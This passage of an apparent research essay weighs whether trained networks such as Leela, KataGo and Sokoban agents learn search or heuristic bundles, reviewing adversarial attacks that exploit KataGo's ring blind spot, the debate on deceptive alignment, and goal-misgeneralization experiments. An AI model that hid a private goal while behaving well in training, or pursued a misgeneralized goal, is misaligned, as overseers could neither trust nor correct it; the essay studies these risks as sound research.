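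This evidence does not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the local rules, and switching off a typical pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5%. Even a compact rule might also appear in the network as hundreds of separate checks, one for each place on the board, because a network with a fixed number of layers has to do much of its computation in parallel. If a short description generates all of those checks, it is debatable whether the network has hundreds of heuristics or one algorithm repeated across the board.

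Arithmetic is a useful comparison because schoolchildren learn general methods that work for numbers of any size. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the parts of each model that affect the answer, which they call a circuit. They then replaced the activations of every other part with averages taken over many arithmetic prompts, and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

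F = (NL(circuit) − NL(∅)) / (NL(full model) − NL(∅))

NL is the model's score for the correct answer divided by its highest score for any answer, and ∅ stands for the model with every part averaged out. If F is 1, the circuit does as well as the whole model. In Llama3-8B, the model described in most detail, F averaged 0.96. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep F high.

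Most of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers is even or falls within a certain range. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little when the model is given 226 − 68, and together they make it the model's answer, though no single neuron works out the result. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to such patterns. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less.

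The researchers defined the patterns themselves, and they acknowledge that the model's own categories may be different. The result may also depend on how numbers are fed to these models. Llama3-8B receives each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it has no separate digits to carry from one column to the next. A model that receives digits one at a time might learn another method. Other researchers have found compact algorithms in small networks trained only on modular addition, so training doesn't always produce a bag of heuristics. But it can do so even for a task with a well-known general solution, which makes a motif library in Leela more plausible.

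### A superhuman Go program that misjudges rings

The best evidence that a very strong player can lack a simple general rule comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The team prevented this with a hand-written rule, then trained a second version, which found a more serious weakness.

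This second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% when KataGo made 4,096 search visits per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits.

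Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, so it has found a weakness in KataGo's play without becoming good at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Others have since used the method to beat several more leading programs.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that the weakness might come from how the network counts a chain's liberties. Each layer of the convolutional network passes information only between nearby points, so the network could count by passing a running total from stone to stone. That works if the chain branches, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round, and the network then counts the same liberties again. Large rings matter in so few ordinary games that training would rarely penalise the mistake. If Wu is right, KataGo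 learned a local rule that gives the correct count in nearly every normal position.

The weakness has been hard to remove. KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with rings, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) then retrained the attacker, and it beat the strongest network of May 2024 in 56% of games, even when that network used 65,536 visits per move.

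Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence training produced a final defender that beat the attackers from earlier rounds but still lost 42% of games to the newest one at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The ring attacks look much alike to people, who find them about equally easy to stop, but learning to stop one did not reliably teach the network to stop the next.

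Tseng and colleagues' last defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. It still lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 visits, so Wu's explanation cannot be complete. According to KataGo's training site, the project released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving its self-play training to transformers in August. The new models are stronger, but the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers will fix the problem by itself.

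*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes a similar gap in a language-based Go model. A group is in atari when it has exactly one liberty. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions, and in each pair a given move puts a group in atari in only one of the two positions. The model answered correctly for both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and answered "atari" for both in 58.1%. It may be recognising groups with few liberties without checking whether exactly one remains. However, the test measures whether the model applies a Go term correctly, which may not reflect how it chooses moves.

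KataGo's losses fit the reassuring argument in one respect. It loses its ring because it misjudges the position, and there is no sign that the loss serves some other goal. But in most of these games KataGo was running a tree search with an explicit standard for comparing moves. Except that people wrote the search, this is the sort of system that the definition of an optimizer describes. It still blundered because its network gave the search bad evaluations, and a learned search could have the same problem. Both a motif library and a mesa-optimizer with patchy knowledge would be expected to blunder in unfamiliar positions, so these blunders can't show which of the two a network is.

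Heuristics also don't have to fail at random. The caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela's late layers pushes the network's choices in the same direction across many positions, even though it isn't a plan. In a more capable system, several such preferences could look much more like competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

### Weak internal reasoning and deception

The reassuring argument looks stronger when applied to deceptive alignment, which requires a lot of reasoning. Some critics of the idea, discussing the language models of 2023, pointed out that a network could simply learn the task, without a private goal or the reasoning that leads from that goal to good behaviour in training. The extra reasoning requires extra circuits, and every circuit restricts what the network's weights can be. On this view, far fewer settings of the weights produce a deceptive network than a straightforward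 one, so training is less likely to find a deceptive one.

The critics also expect training to favour short, parallel computations over long chains of steps. Two independent circuits that each need half the layers can sit at various depths relative to each other, whereas the steps of one long chain have to stay in order, so more settings of the weights should implement the parallel solution. A motif library fits this description well, since a network can check many motifs at once.

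They cited the reversal curse as evidence that internal reasoning was weak. A language model with this limitation learns "A is B" but fails to infer "B is A". They argued that a model that can't make this inference is unlikely to reason from a private goal to a detailed understanding of what its trainers reward.

Defenders of the deceptive-alignment argument reply that learning what training rewards is difficult for any network. A network with a long-term goal could work it out as needed, while one without such a goal might have to store a long specification of it. Training could then find the network with the long-term goal more easily. Which is easier to find depends on how much each solution has to store and compute, so counting circuits doesn't settle the question. The reversal curse is also old evidence, because language models have improved greatly since 2023.

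Deception is implausible for Leela itself because the network receives chess positions and has no information about training, developers or the possibility of modification. It couldn't reason about them even if it ran an excellent tree search. So its apparent inability to deceive anyone doesn't particularly support the motif account, and is weak evidence about systems that do have such information.

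### Growth by adding heuristics

Some direct evidence supports the expectation of gradual growth. Nikankin and colleagues tracked the arithmetic heuristics through the training of Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers published intermediate versions. They studied versions from 23,000 training steps, the earliest that did arithmetic well, to 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up steadily over that period. At each stage, the heuristics that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. Switching off the neurons relevant to a prompt badly damaged accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the model had used a different method earlier.

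In 2024 a LessWrong writer proposed a much broader hypothesis, that neural networks in general may consist only of heuristics. These are simple, local functions learned from the training data, and later layers use the outputs of earlier ones. The writer was cautious about what this would mean for alignment, but thought it made sudden jumps in performance less likely. AI systems would probably become very good at some things while staying bad at others, and they could be economically useful while remaining incoherent in other ways. That would be modestly reassuring, because the mesa-optimization argument is mainly about coherent objectives.

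However, steady growth inside a network can look sudden from outside. On average, more heuristics applied to the sums Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push toward the correct answer was slightly weaker. When that push is almost strong enough, a small improvement can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Long tasks exaggerate the effect. If a system completes each of ten independent steps with probability 0.8, it finishes the whole task 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. At 0.95 per step, it finishes about 60% of the time, which would look like a sharp jump to someone who tracked only completed tasks.

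A more basic objection is that simple parts don't limit what the whole can do. A computer can run a tree search even though it consists of logic gates, each far simpler than a chess motif. The LessWrong writer concedes that enough heuristics can approximate any function, so any high-level behaviour could emerge from them, and that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited. Without a limit on their number, the hypothesis is compatible with every kind of mesa-optimizer, including a deceptive one, so it cannot be evidence against them.

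The motif account therefore weakens the risk argument only if it limits how the heuristics combine. p.b.'s version does, because it predicts that a network can't find a tactic whose pattern was missing from its training data.

If the prediction held, it would count against Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Leela would be evidence that training can produce great skill without learned search, though only in a network with 15 layers that chooses its move in a single pass. With more layers or more computation, search might become the easier solution to learn.

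## The case that motif look-ahead is a step towards learned search

Even if Leela looks ahead mainly by using motifs, training might eventually turn some of them into search. Look-ahead appeared in the network without anyone programming it, and some of its parts work in many kinds of position. The heads that follow piece movement aren't tied to any particular tactic, and Cruz found similar mechanisms for moves at different depths. A harder task, a larger network or more computation might favour combining these parts into a procedure that also finds tactics absent from the training data. If so, Leela would support the claim that training can produce an unintended mesa-optimizer.

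Jenner doesn't make this argument, but he began his project fairly sure that any network as strong as Leela had to do something like search. He was surprised that his team could so easily find evidence of look-ahead while learning little about the algorithm behind it. Their results therefore can't show whether the shared parts became more general during training.

### Learning from a search

Nobody programmed look-ahead into Leela's policy network directly, but the network learns from the results of a hand-written tree search. It may have developed look-ahead because it was trained to match those results in a huge number of positions. Most machine learning tasks don't provide training targets of this kind.

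This objection makes Leela weaker evidence that look-ahead arises without prompting, but it is still some evidence. The training targets rewarded the right answers without specifying how to reach them, and the network learned to use future moves to produce them.

Other chess networks have the same problem. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, which also searches, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Leela's developers describe that work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2025) uses networks that learn from human games, but human players also calculate moves ahead. Good chess moves nearly always come from search by a person or a program, so a task in which the network learns from reward alone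 would be a better test of the objection.

### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect learned search even when there is no search to imitate. Some tasks require a very complex policy, and training tends to favour simpler networks. A procedure for working out what to do in each situation may be far shorter than the full policy, so training may favour a network that stores the procedure instead. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of a book of chess openings. A much shorter program that searches through the consequences of moves could in principle arrive at the same openings.

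Compression could favour search even if the training data contained a single task. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. A general method for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn. Training that selected strongly enough for short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

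They also use a simple model to show why variety should strengthen the effect. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, and each requires a completely different policy. Training can apply a total of P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. It uses f(x) of those bits to build a network that performs x bits of search each time it runs. The remaining bits go into tuning the policy directly, and training has to divide them among the N situations. The search needs no such division, because it works in full on whatever situation the network faces. The best amount of internal search is

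x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

An extra bit of internal search is worth having as long as training uses fewer than N bits to produce it, or f′(x) < N, where N is the number of kinds of situation. The limit is ten bits when there are ten kinds of situation, but with a million, the extra bit is worth almost any number of bits that training can supply, until the network runs out of computation.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful one for chess is that every situation needs its own policy, because a motif is useful in many positions. If a few thousand motifs cover most of what matters, N is closer to a few thousand than to the enormous number of possible positions. Variety would then still favour search, but much less strongly.

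The paper also discusses which tasks and networks make learned search more likely. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so search would not improve it. Chess, Go and shogi have too many positions for simple rules to be enough, but heuristic-guided tree search works in all three games. The network also needs enough capacity to represent a search. A bias toward simple solutions should favour search, while a penalty on running time should favour heuristics that training has worked out in advance. Memory should also make search more likely, because the network can save intermediate results and continue from them.

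Gradient descent, the usual training method, also has to be able to reach a search algorithm. It changes a network in small steps, so there has to be a series of gradually better networks that leads to one. This could be a serious obstacle, because much of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all.

Leela meets these conditions only in part. Chess is the right kind of task, but the policy network runs in a single pass of fixed length and carries no working memory from one move to the next. Motif look-ahead could matter most for reachability. A network that represents a future rook move, tracks where the rook could go next and brings that information back to the present move already has several parts of a search, and each part can improve its play before the rest exist. I think this is the best reason to see motifs as a step towards search. But training might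 never go further, because adding one more motif could always improve play more in the short term than making the existing ones more general.

### Whether gradient descent favours short programs

Ivan Vendrov (2022) disputes the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. He defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. He points out that you can't tell how long a program takes to run from its length. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. Human programmers like short programs because their time usually costs more than the computer's.

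With gradient descent, by contrast, developers fix the number of layers, the computation in each layer and the memory in advance, and training adjusts the weights to perform as well as possible within those limits. Any computation the network uses to examine candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy. Vendrov thinks the result could well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics. He also doubts that gradient descent selects for short descriptions strongly enough to make up for the computation that search requires.

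He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes. Heuristics offer no shortcut there, so search is at little or no disadvantage, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to favour it. His argument also applies only to search. He allows that training could select for other goal-directed processes, such as one that, like a thermostat, compares the present state with a desired one and acts on the difference.

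*Searching for Search* raises a further problem for transformers. A programmer can write an evaluation function once and call it thousands of times. In a transformer, information passes through each layer only once and each layer has its own weights, so the network has to learn a separate copy of the function wherever it needs one. A search program may therefore lose much of the advantage of being short.

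Leela's piece-movement heads seem to illustrate this duplication, since Jenner and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly through the layers. Each head works on the whole board at once, so many squares share it. But the layers don't share heads with each other, so training had to produce something like the knight's move many times.

Vendrov later added a note to his post citing two counterarguments from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, about general-purpose heuristics and how search problems contain smaller search problems. In Wentworth's view, a general search takes in a problem and returns a plan, without necessarily listing complete plans and testing each one.

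Some heuristics come from a general method: ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier version. If you ignore a maze's walls, the shortest route is a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a rough guide to which corridors to explore first. This heuristic depends on the maze being a physical space, but it works for any start and finish. A network could therefore learn one set of heuristics for its environment and use it for many problems.

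Subproblems are another reason a network might learn a general procedure. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may involve finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same method can do both. A single procedure that accepts different inputs takes less space than a separate procedure for each part of the journey. Chess has a similar structure, since each move leaves the opponent with the same kind of problem from the other side. But Leela's network is poorly suited to reusing a procedure this way, because it can't run the same layer again on the new problem.

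Wentworth and Vendrov disagree partly about what the word "search" means. People solving hard problems may consider only a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstractions and analogies for the rest. Wentworth counts this as an efficient general search, while Vendrov calls it not very search-like. They also disagree about what training favours, which probably depends on how much computation a general procedure needs and how often the network can reuse it. Vendrov is less sure about AlphaZero's policy network, on which Leela's is modelled. He expects it doesn't search, but suspects it might fail in ways similar to a system that does, because it learned to imitate a search's results.

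### Why the likely result is a mixture

A search program can take fewer bits to store than a large library of motifs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network could play well by storing either 10,000 motifs at 200 bits each or a search program of 50,000 bits. The motifs would take up 2,000,000 bits, 40 times as many as the search program. The library would be smaller only if it had fewer than 250 motifs.

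Suppose every position has 30 legal moves and the search looks three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. It has to examine 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines. The motif library only has to check which of its patterns are present, and it can check many at the same time. If the network has enough computation for only a few hundred lines, it can't run the search, however short the program is.

Heuristics can make the search feasible. If they keep only three moves at each step, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lines remain, a thousandth of the original number. But the heuristics also take up space. If 1,000 motifs are enough to pick out the promising moves, the search and its heuristics need 250,000 bits, an eighth of the full library. If picking them well requires all 10,000 motifs, the total is 2,050,000 bits, and the search saves no space. It might still justify the extra 2.5% if it caught exceptions that the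 motifs missed.

Narrowing the search also loses some good lines. If the heuristics keep the right move 95% of the time at each of three steps, the whole line survives in about 86% of positions (0.95³). The right moves they discard will often be surprising sacrifices, where search would have helped most.

When memory and computation are both limited, the likely result is therefore a mixture in which motifs suggest moves and a shallow search checks some of them. Leela's full engine is a hand-built example. A commenter on Vendrov's post expected training to arrive at something similar, with many heuristics guiding a much more efficient search. If so, stronger pressure would gradually change how much a network relies on each part, rather than make it discard its motifs and start searching. This fits Jenner's view of a continuous spectrum better than p.b.'s expectation of a turning point.

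### Sokoban agents that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Sokoban provides the test that chess doesn't, because researchers have trained strong Sokoban networks on reward alone, without a tree search to imitate.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one such network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each action and carries its internal state forward to the next action. Training rewarded it for pushing boxes onto targets and finishing levels, with a small penalty for each step. After training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

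Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions traced routes across the board. The routes tended to grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

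The researchers then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probes' patterns for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases in the first set and 56.2% to 80.6% in the second. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases on average. Jenner's team had no comparable result for Leela.

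*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, that match the layout of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means roughly that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. Repeatedly erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. By editing the channels for box and agent movement, the researchers made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 88.1% of cases.

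The planning procedure uses a few rules, which the network applies everywhere on the board:

- It marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes, targets and the agent.
- It extends each route one square at a time, with a preference for going straight over turning.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
- If two routes for a box compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

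Some channels also hold a route for later use, so two boxes can pass through the same square at different times. Although the network had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards, Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network fits the search part of the definition well, because it develops several routes, abandons some and chooses among the rest. It is less clear whether it has an explicitly represented objective. Positive numbers do spread from the targets along the routes, and the researchers compare these numbers to an estimate of each action's value. But the numbers don't reflect a route's length, even though every step reduced the reward in training. Shorter routes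 usually win because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could use this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. At least this preference comes from how the procedure runs rather than from a stored standard for comparing finished plans. Whether someone could replace the network's goal is a separate question.

These results answer the objection about imitation, because planning developed here without a search to copy. They also show how simple rules can add up to search. "Extend the route by one square" is as local as any motif, but applied repeatedly it can handle unfamiliar layouts. Leela would have to learn such a rule again in each layer that used it.

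Sokoban is also a favourable case for learned search. Its walls vary from level to level, so there are few patterns to memorise, much like the mazes in Vendrov's exception. The network also has memory and reuses its weights, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to favour learned search. The network's success is therefore consistent with both sides of the dispute, and it is weaker evidence about chess, where patterns are plentiful.

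Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a network more like Leela's, with 24 blocks of layers, separate weights for each block and no memory. Probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth. In two of four example levels, the network had a working plan by the tenth block. Reusing weights may therefore make planning easier to learn without being essential.

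Neither study shows motifs turning into search. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their main agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its representations of future movements were well formed. This links the representations to planning, but Bush and colleagues didn't test whether an earlier version had solved levels by recognising patterns. The planner could have developed from such patterns or separately from them.

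### Chess strength and network depth

If chess networks tend to develop search, more layers should help, because each layer allows another step of search. Ruoss and colleagues tested the effect of depth while trying to distil Stockfish into transformers. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced about 15 billion training examples. Each transformer receives a position and one legal move and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate.

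The largest network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues argue that it can't have memorised its answers, because almost every game soon reaches new positions. They also argue that it has learned an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm. Its success on new positions rules out a simple list of remembered boards but not a motif library, which can also handle new positions if they contain familiar patterns.

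For the depth test, the researchers trained smaller networks that all had the same number of parameters, so the deeper ones were narrower.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

Performance was much better with eight layers than with two or four, but hardly changed with more. The test used 1,000 puzzles, so the differences among the three deepest networks could easily be chance. Ruoss and colleagues had suggested that transformers might run the repeated steps of a search across their layers, which would let deeper networks look further ahead. The large improvement by eight layers fits that idea, but the lack of improvement from 16 to 32 layers suggests that the network did not learn to use the extra layers for a deeper search. A commenter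 on Jenner's post attributed the plateau to the difficulty of learning look-ahead when layers can't share weights, and asked whether shared weights would help.

The plateau is weaker evidence against search than it appears. The deeper networks had less capacity in each layer, and larger networks might behave differently. The program also runs the network once for each available move and compares the results, so the network itself has less need to compare first moves.

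In the same study's tournament among the programs, an earlier Leela network had a rating of 2292 when it chose moves from its policy alone and 2858 with a tree search of 400 simulations per move. Search also raised its puzzle score from 88.6% to 99.6%. These differences are a rough measure of how much strength a single pass leaves unused. A policy network that could do more of this search internally would match its training targets better, so training strongly favors such a network. The large remaining gap suggests that training has so far produced only a limited substitute for search within a single pass.

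## The case that a broad set of heuristics is enough for risk

On one view, estimates of the risk from learned goals should hardly change if Leela's motifs never develop into search. A large set of learned rules could still steer a system competently toward the wrong result if the rules covered many situations and mostly pushed toward that result.

This view is older than the chess experiments. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI safety, argued for it in a public exchange with Hubinger soon after *Risks from Learned Optimization* appeared. He first objected that the paper's definition of a mesa-optimizer seems to exclude people. People usually consider at most three or four options when making a decision, so the heuristics that suggest those options largely determine what they choose. He also saw little reason to think that the brain compares the options against an explicit objective. People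 can be dangerous anyway, so he concluded that danger doesn't require a mesa-optimizer.

Others replied that people do sometimes search for ways to reach an explicit goal. One commenter imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all day, Bob works on it for an hour a day, and Carol would leave only if she came across an open door. The guards should treat Bob like Alice, even though his days look much like Carol's. If that is right, a network that searches only occasionally could pose most of the risk of one that always searches.

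One of Hubinger's co-authors was willing to drop the claim that dangerous agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from what training selected for.

### An agent made of conditions and responses

Barnett described an agent that repeatedly works out which of several situations it is in and performs the actions listed for that situation. Programmers call such a list a switch statement. The agent never generates alternatives or ranks them.

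His example is a lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. Two flags mark each pad, but in training every pad also happens to be red. The agent could learn three rules. If red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it swaps those settings, and if red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. These rules land it on the pads in training. If it later meets blue pads and a red crater, the same rules will steer it to the crater.

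Barnett points out that this agent locates the red ground correctly. Learning more about the world wouldn't correct its behaviour, because none of its rules concern pads. In that respect, the failure is closer to having a wrong goal than to holding a false belief about where the pad is.

A lander with three rules poses little risk. To make the agent more competent, Barnett allowed each response to be a subroutine of any complexity, such as one that proves a theorem or computes the fastest route to Paris. The outer loop would still only match situations to responses. He saw no fundamental limit on how capable such an agent could become.

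### What survives Hubinger's objections

Hubinger first replied that the switch statement gives the agent an objective with several pieces, one for each situation. He found such objectives natural and thought they fit the mesa-optimization framework.

Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Describing this person as maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails only restates the instruction in a clumsier form. A calculator also "maximizes" the probability of displaying whatever its program makes it display. If every system has an objective in this sense, we learn nothing about how a system works by saying that it has one.

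Barnett also expected that a tool for finding a network's stored objective would fail on an agent built from nested conditions and loops. But Hubinger thought that people could read a fixed list of conditions fairly easily, and that understanding the optimization would be the hard part. He was more concerned about agents whose objective changes in a feedback loop with their own optimization, possibly through many layers.

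In his second reply, Hubinger said that a simple agent may well misgeneralize without search, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably need optimization. He said he was quite uncertain about this. Barnett's more capable agent doesn't refute it, because finding the fastest route to Paris is itself a search. Another commenter objected that the example fails if its subroutines search over actions, and asked why humans evolved to search if heuristics would have worked equally well. The commenter withdrew the objection after Barnett explained that he allowed such searches. Barnett was claiming that the misdirection came from the outer loop.

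The lander example supports a smaller claim than it seemed to, but it still shows that the part of a system that makes it competent can be separate from the part that sends it in the wrong direction. Someone who inspected the route-finder would find the harmless objective of reaching a given place quickly, while the fault would be in the rule that chose the destination. Failing to find a search with a bad objective therefore doesn't rule out competent misbehaviour.

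The exchange doesn't establish that a system with no search at all could be competent enough to be dangerous. The case for risk from a pure library of tactical patterns depends on that claim, because such a library has no search procedure to call.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Barnett also proposed a test in which an agent collects keys to open chests in a maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues built it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and trained an agent with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Only opening chests earned reward, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

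The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen. Barnett had suggested that a network could do well in such a maze with a simple rule: follow the wall until a key comes into view, then go to it. The inventory mistake is consistent with an attraction to things that look like keys, though a planner that misread the screen might make the same mistake.

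The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made this failure much less common.

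They also investigated which wrong goal the agent had learned. The training method uses one output to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. The estimate was highest when the agent stood beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. Its actions fitted the goal "move right", although its estimates fitted "reach the wall". As with Leela, the network doesn't seem to choose its actions according to the estimate.

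Langosco and colleagues needed a way to distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary blundering. They compared two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first explanation is that the agent pursues some reward function R. The second is that it follows some fixed policy d, which need not serve a goal. The weights η represent how plausible each candidate was beforehand. The agent counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward but the first explanation fits its paths better on average.

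In a small grid, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a −log p of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, where a lower value means a better fit. An agent that had memorised its moves and got stuck when it started from a new point scored 72 and 69. The test separates the two failures well, but it uses only behaviour, so Barnett's lander could pass as an agent with a goal.

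*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explicitly defines this failure independently of the mechanism that produces it. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. It doesn't have to represent that goal internally.

In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and a partner that knows the order shows the way. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it past obstacles and kept following it even though it could observe the repeated penalties. When they instead flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of competence. The agent got much less reward from following the bad partner than from getting stuck.

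Another of their agents trained in episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned reward. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. Shah and colleagues also gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask the user for. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still asked what 6 was before answering.

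These demonstrations show that the failure can happen. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it would arise otherwise.

### Newer experiments

Later work clarifies when the failure occurs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the proportion α of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal call for different behaviour. If the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the substitute instead loses at most α on average. Training that accepts any policy within ε of the best average reward can therefore end with such a policy when α is no larger than ε.

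In two of the three grid worlds tested, a new version of keys and chests and a maze where cheese usually sits in one corner, agents given standard training misgeneralized until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, a maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that select levels by regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a level θ and what the current policy π earns there:

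G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

If an agent ignores the cheese, levels with cheese away from the corner have high regret, so regret-based training shows the agent more of those levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. In the keys and chests environment, one of them did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts, which rarely succeeded where chests were scarce. With an exact calculation of the best reward, the same method worked at every positive proportion tested, down to 0.001%.

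This remedy acts on behaviour and doesn't depend on whether the agent searches. It also needs a correct reward and a way to produce situations where the goals lead to different behaviour.

The heuristics argument also needs rules that keep pushing in one direction in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer some evidence that this can happen. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, one object at a time. They then put two objects in each maze, for 276 pairs in all, including a colour and shapes that no agent had seen in training. For each agent, they gave every object a score s and modelled its choices as

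P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

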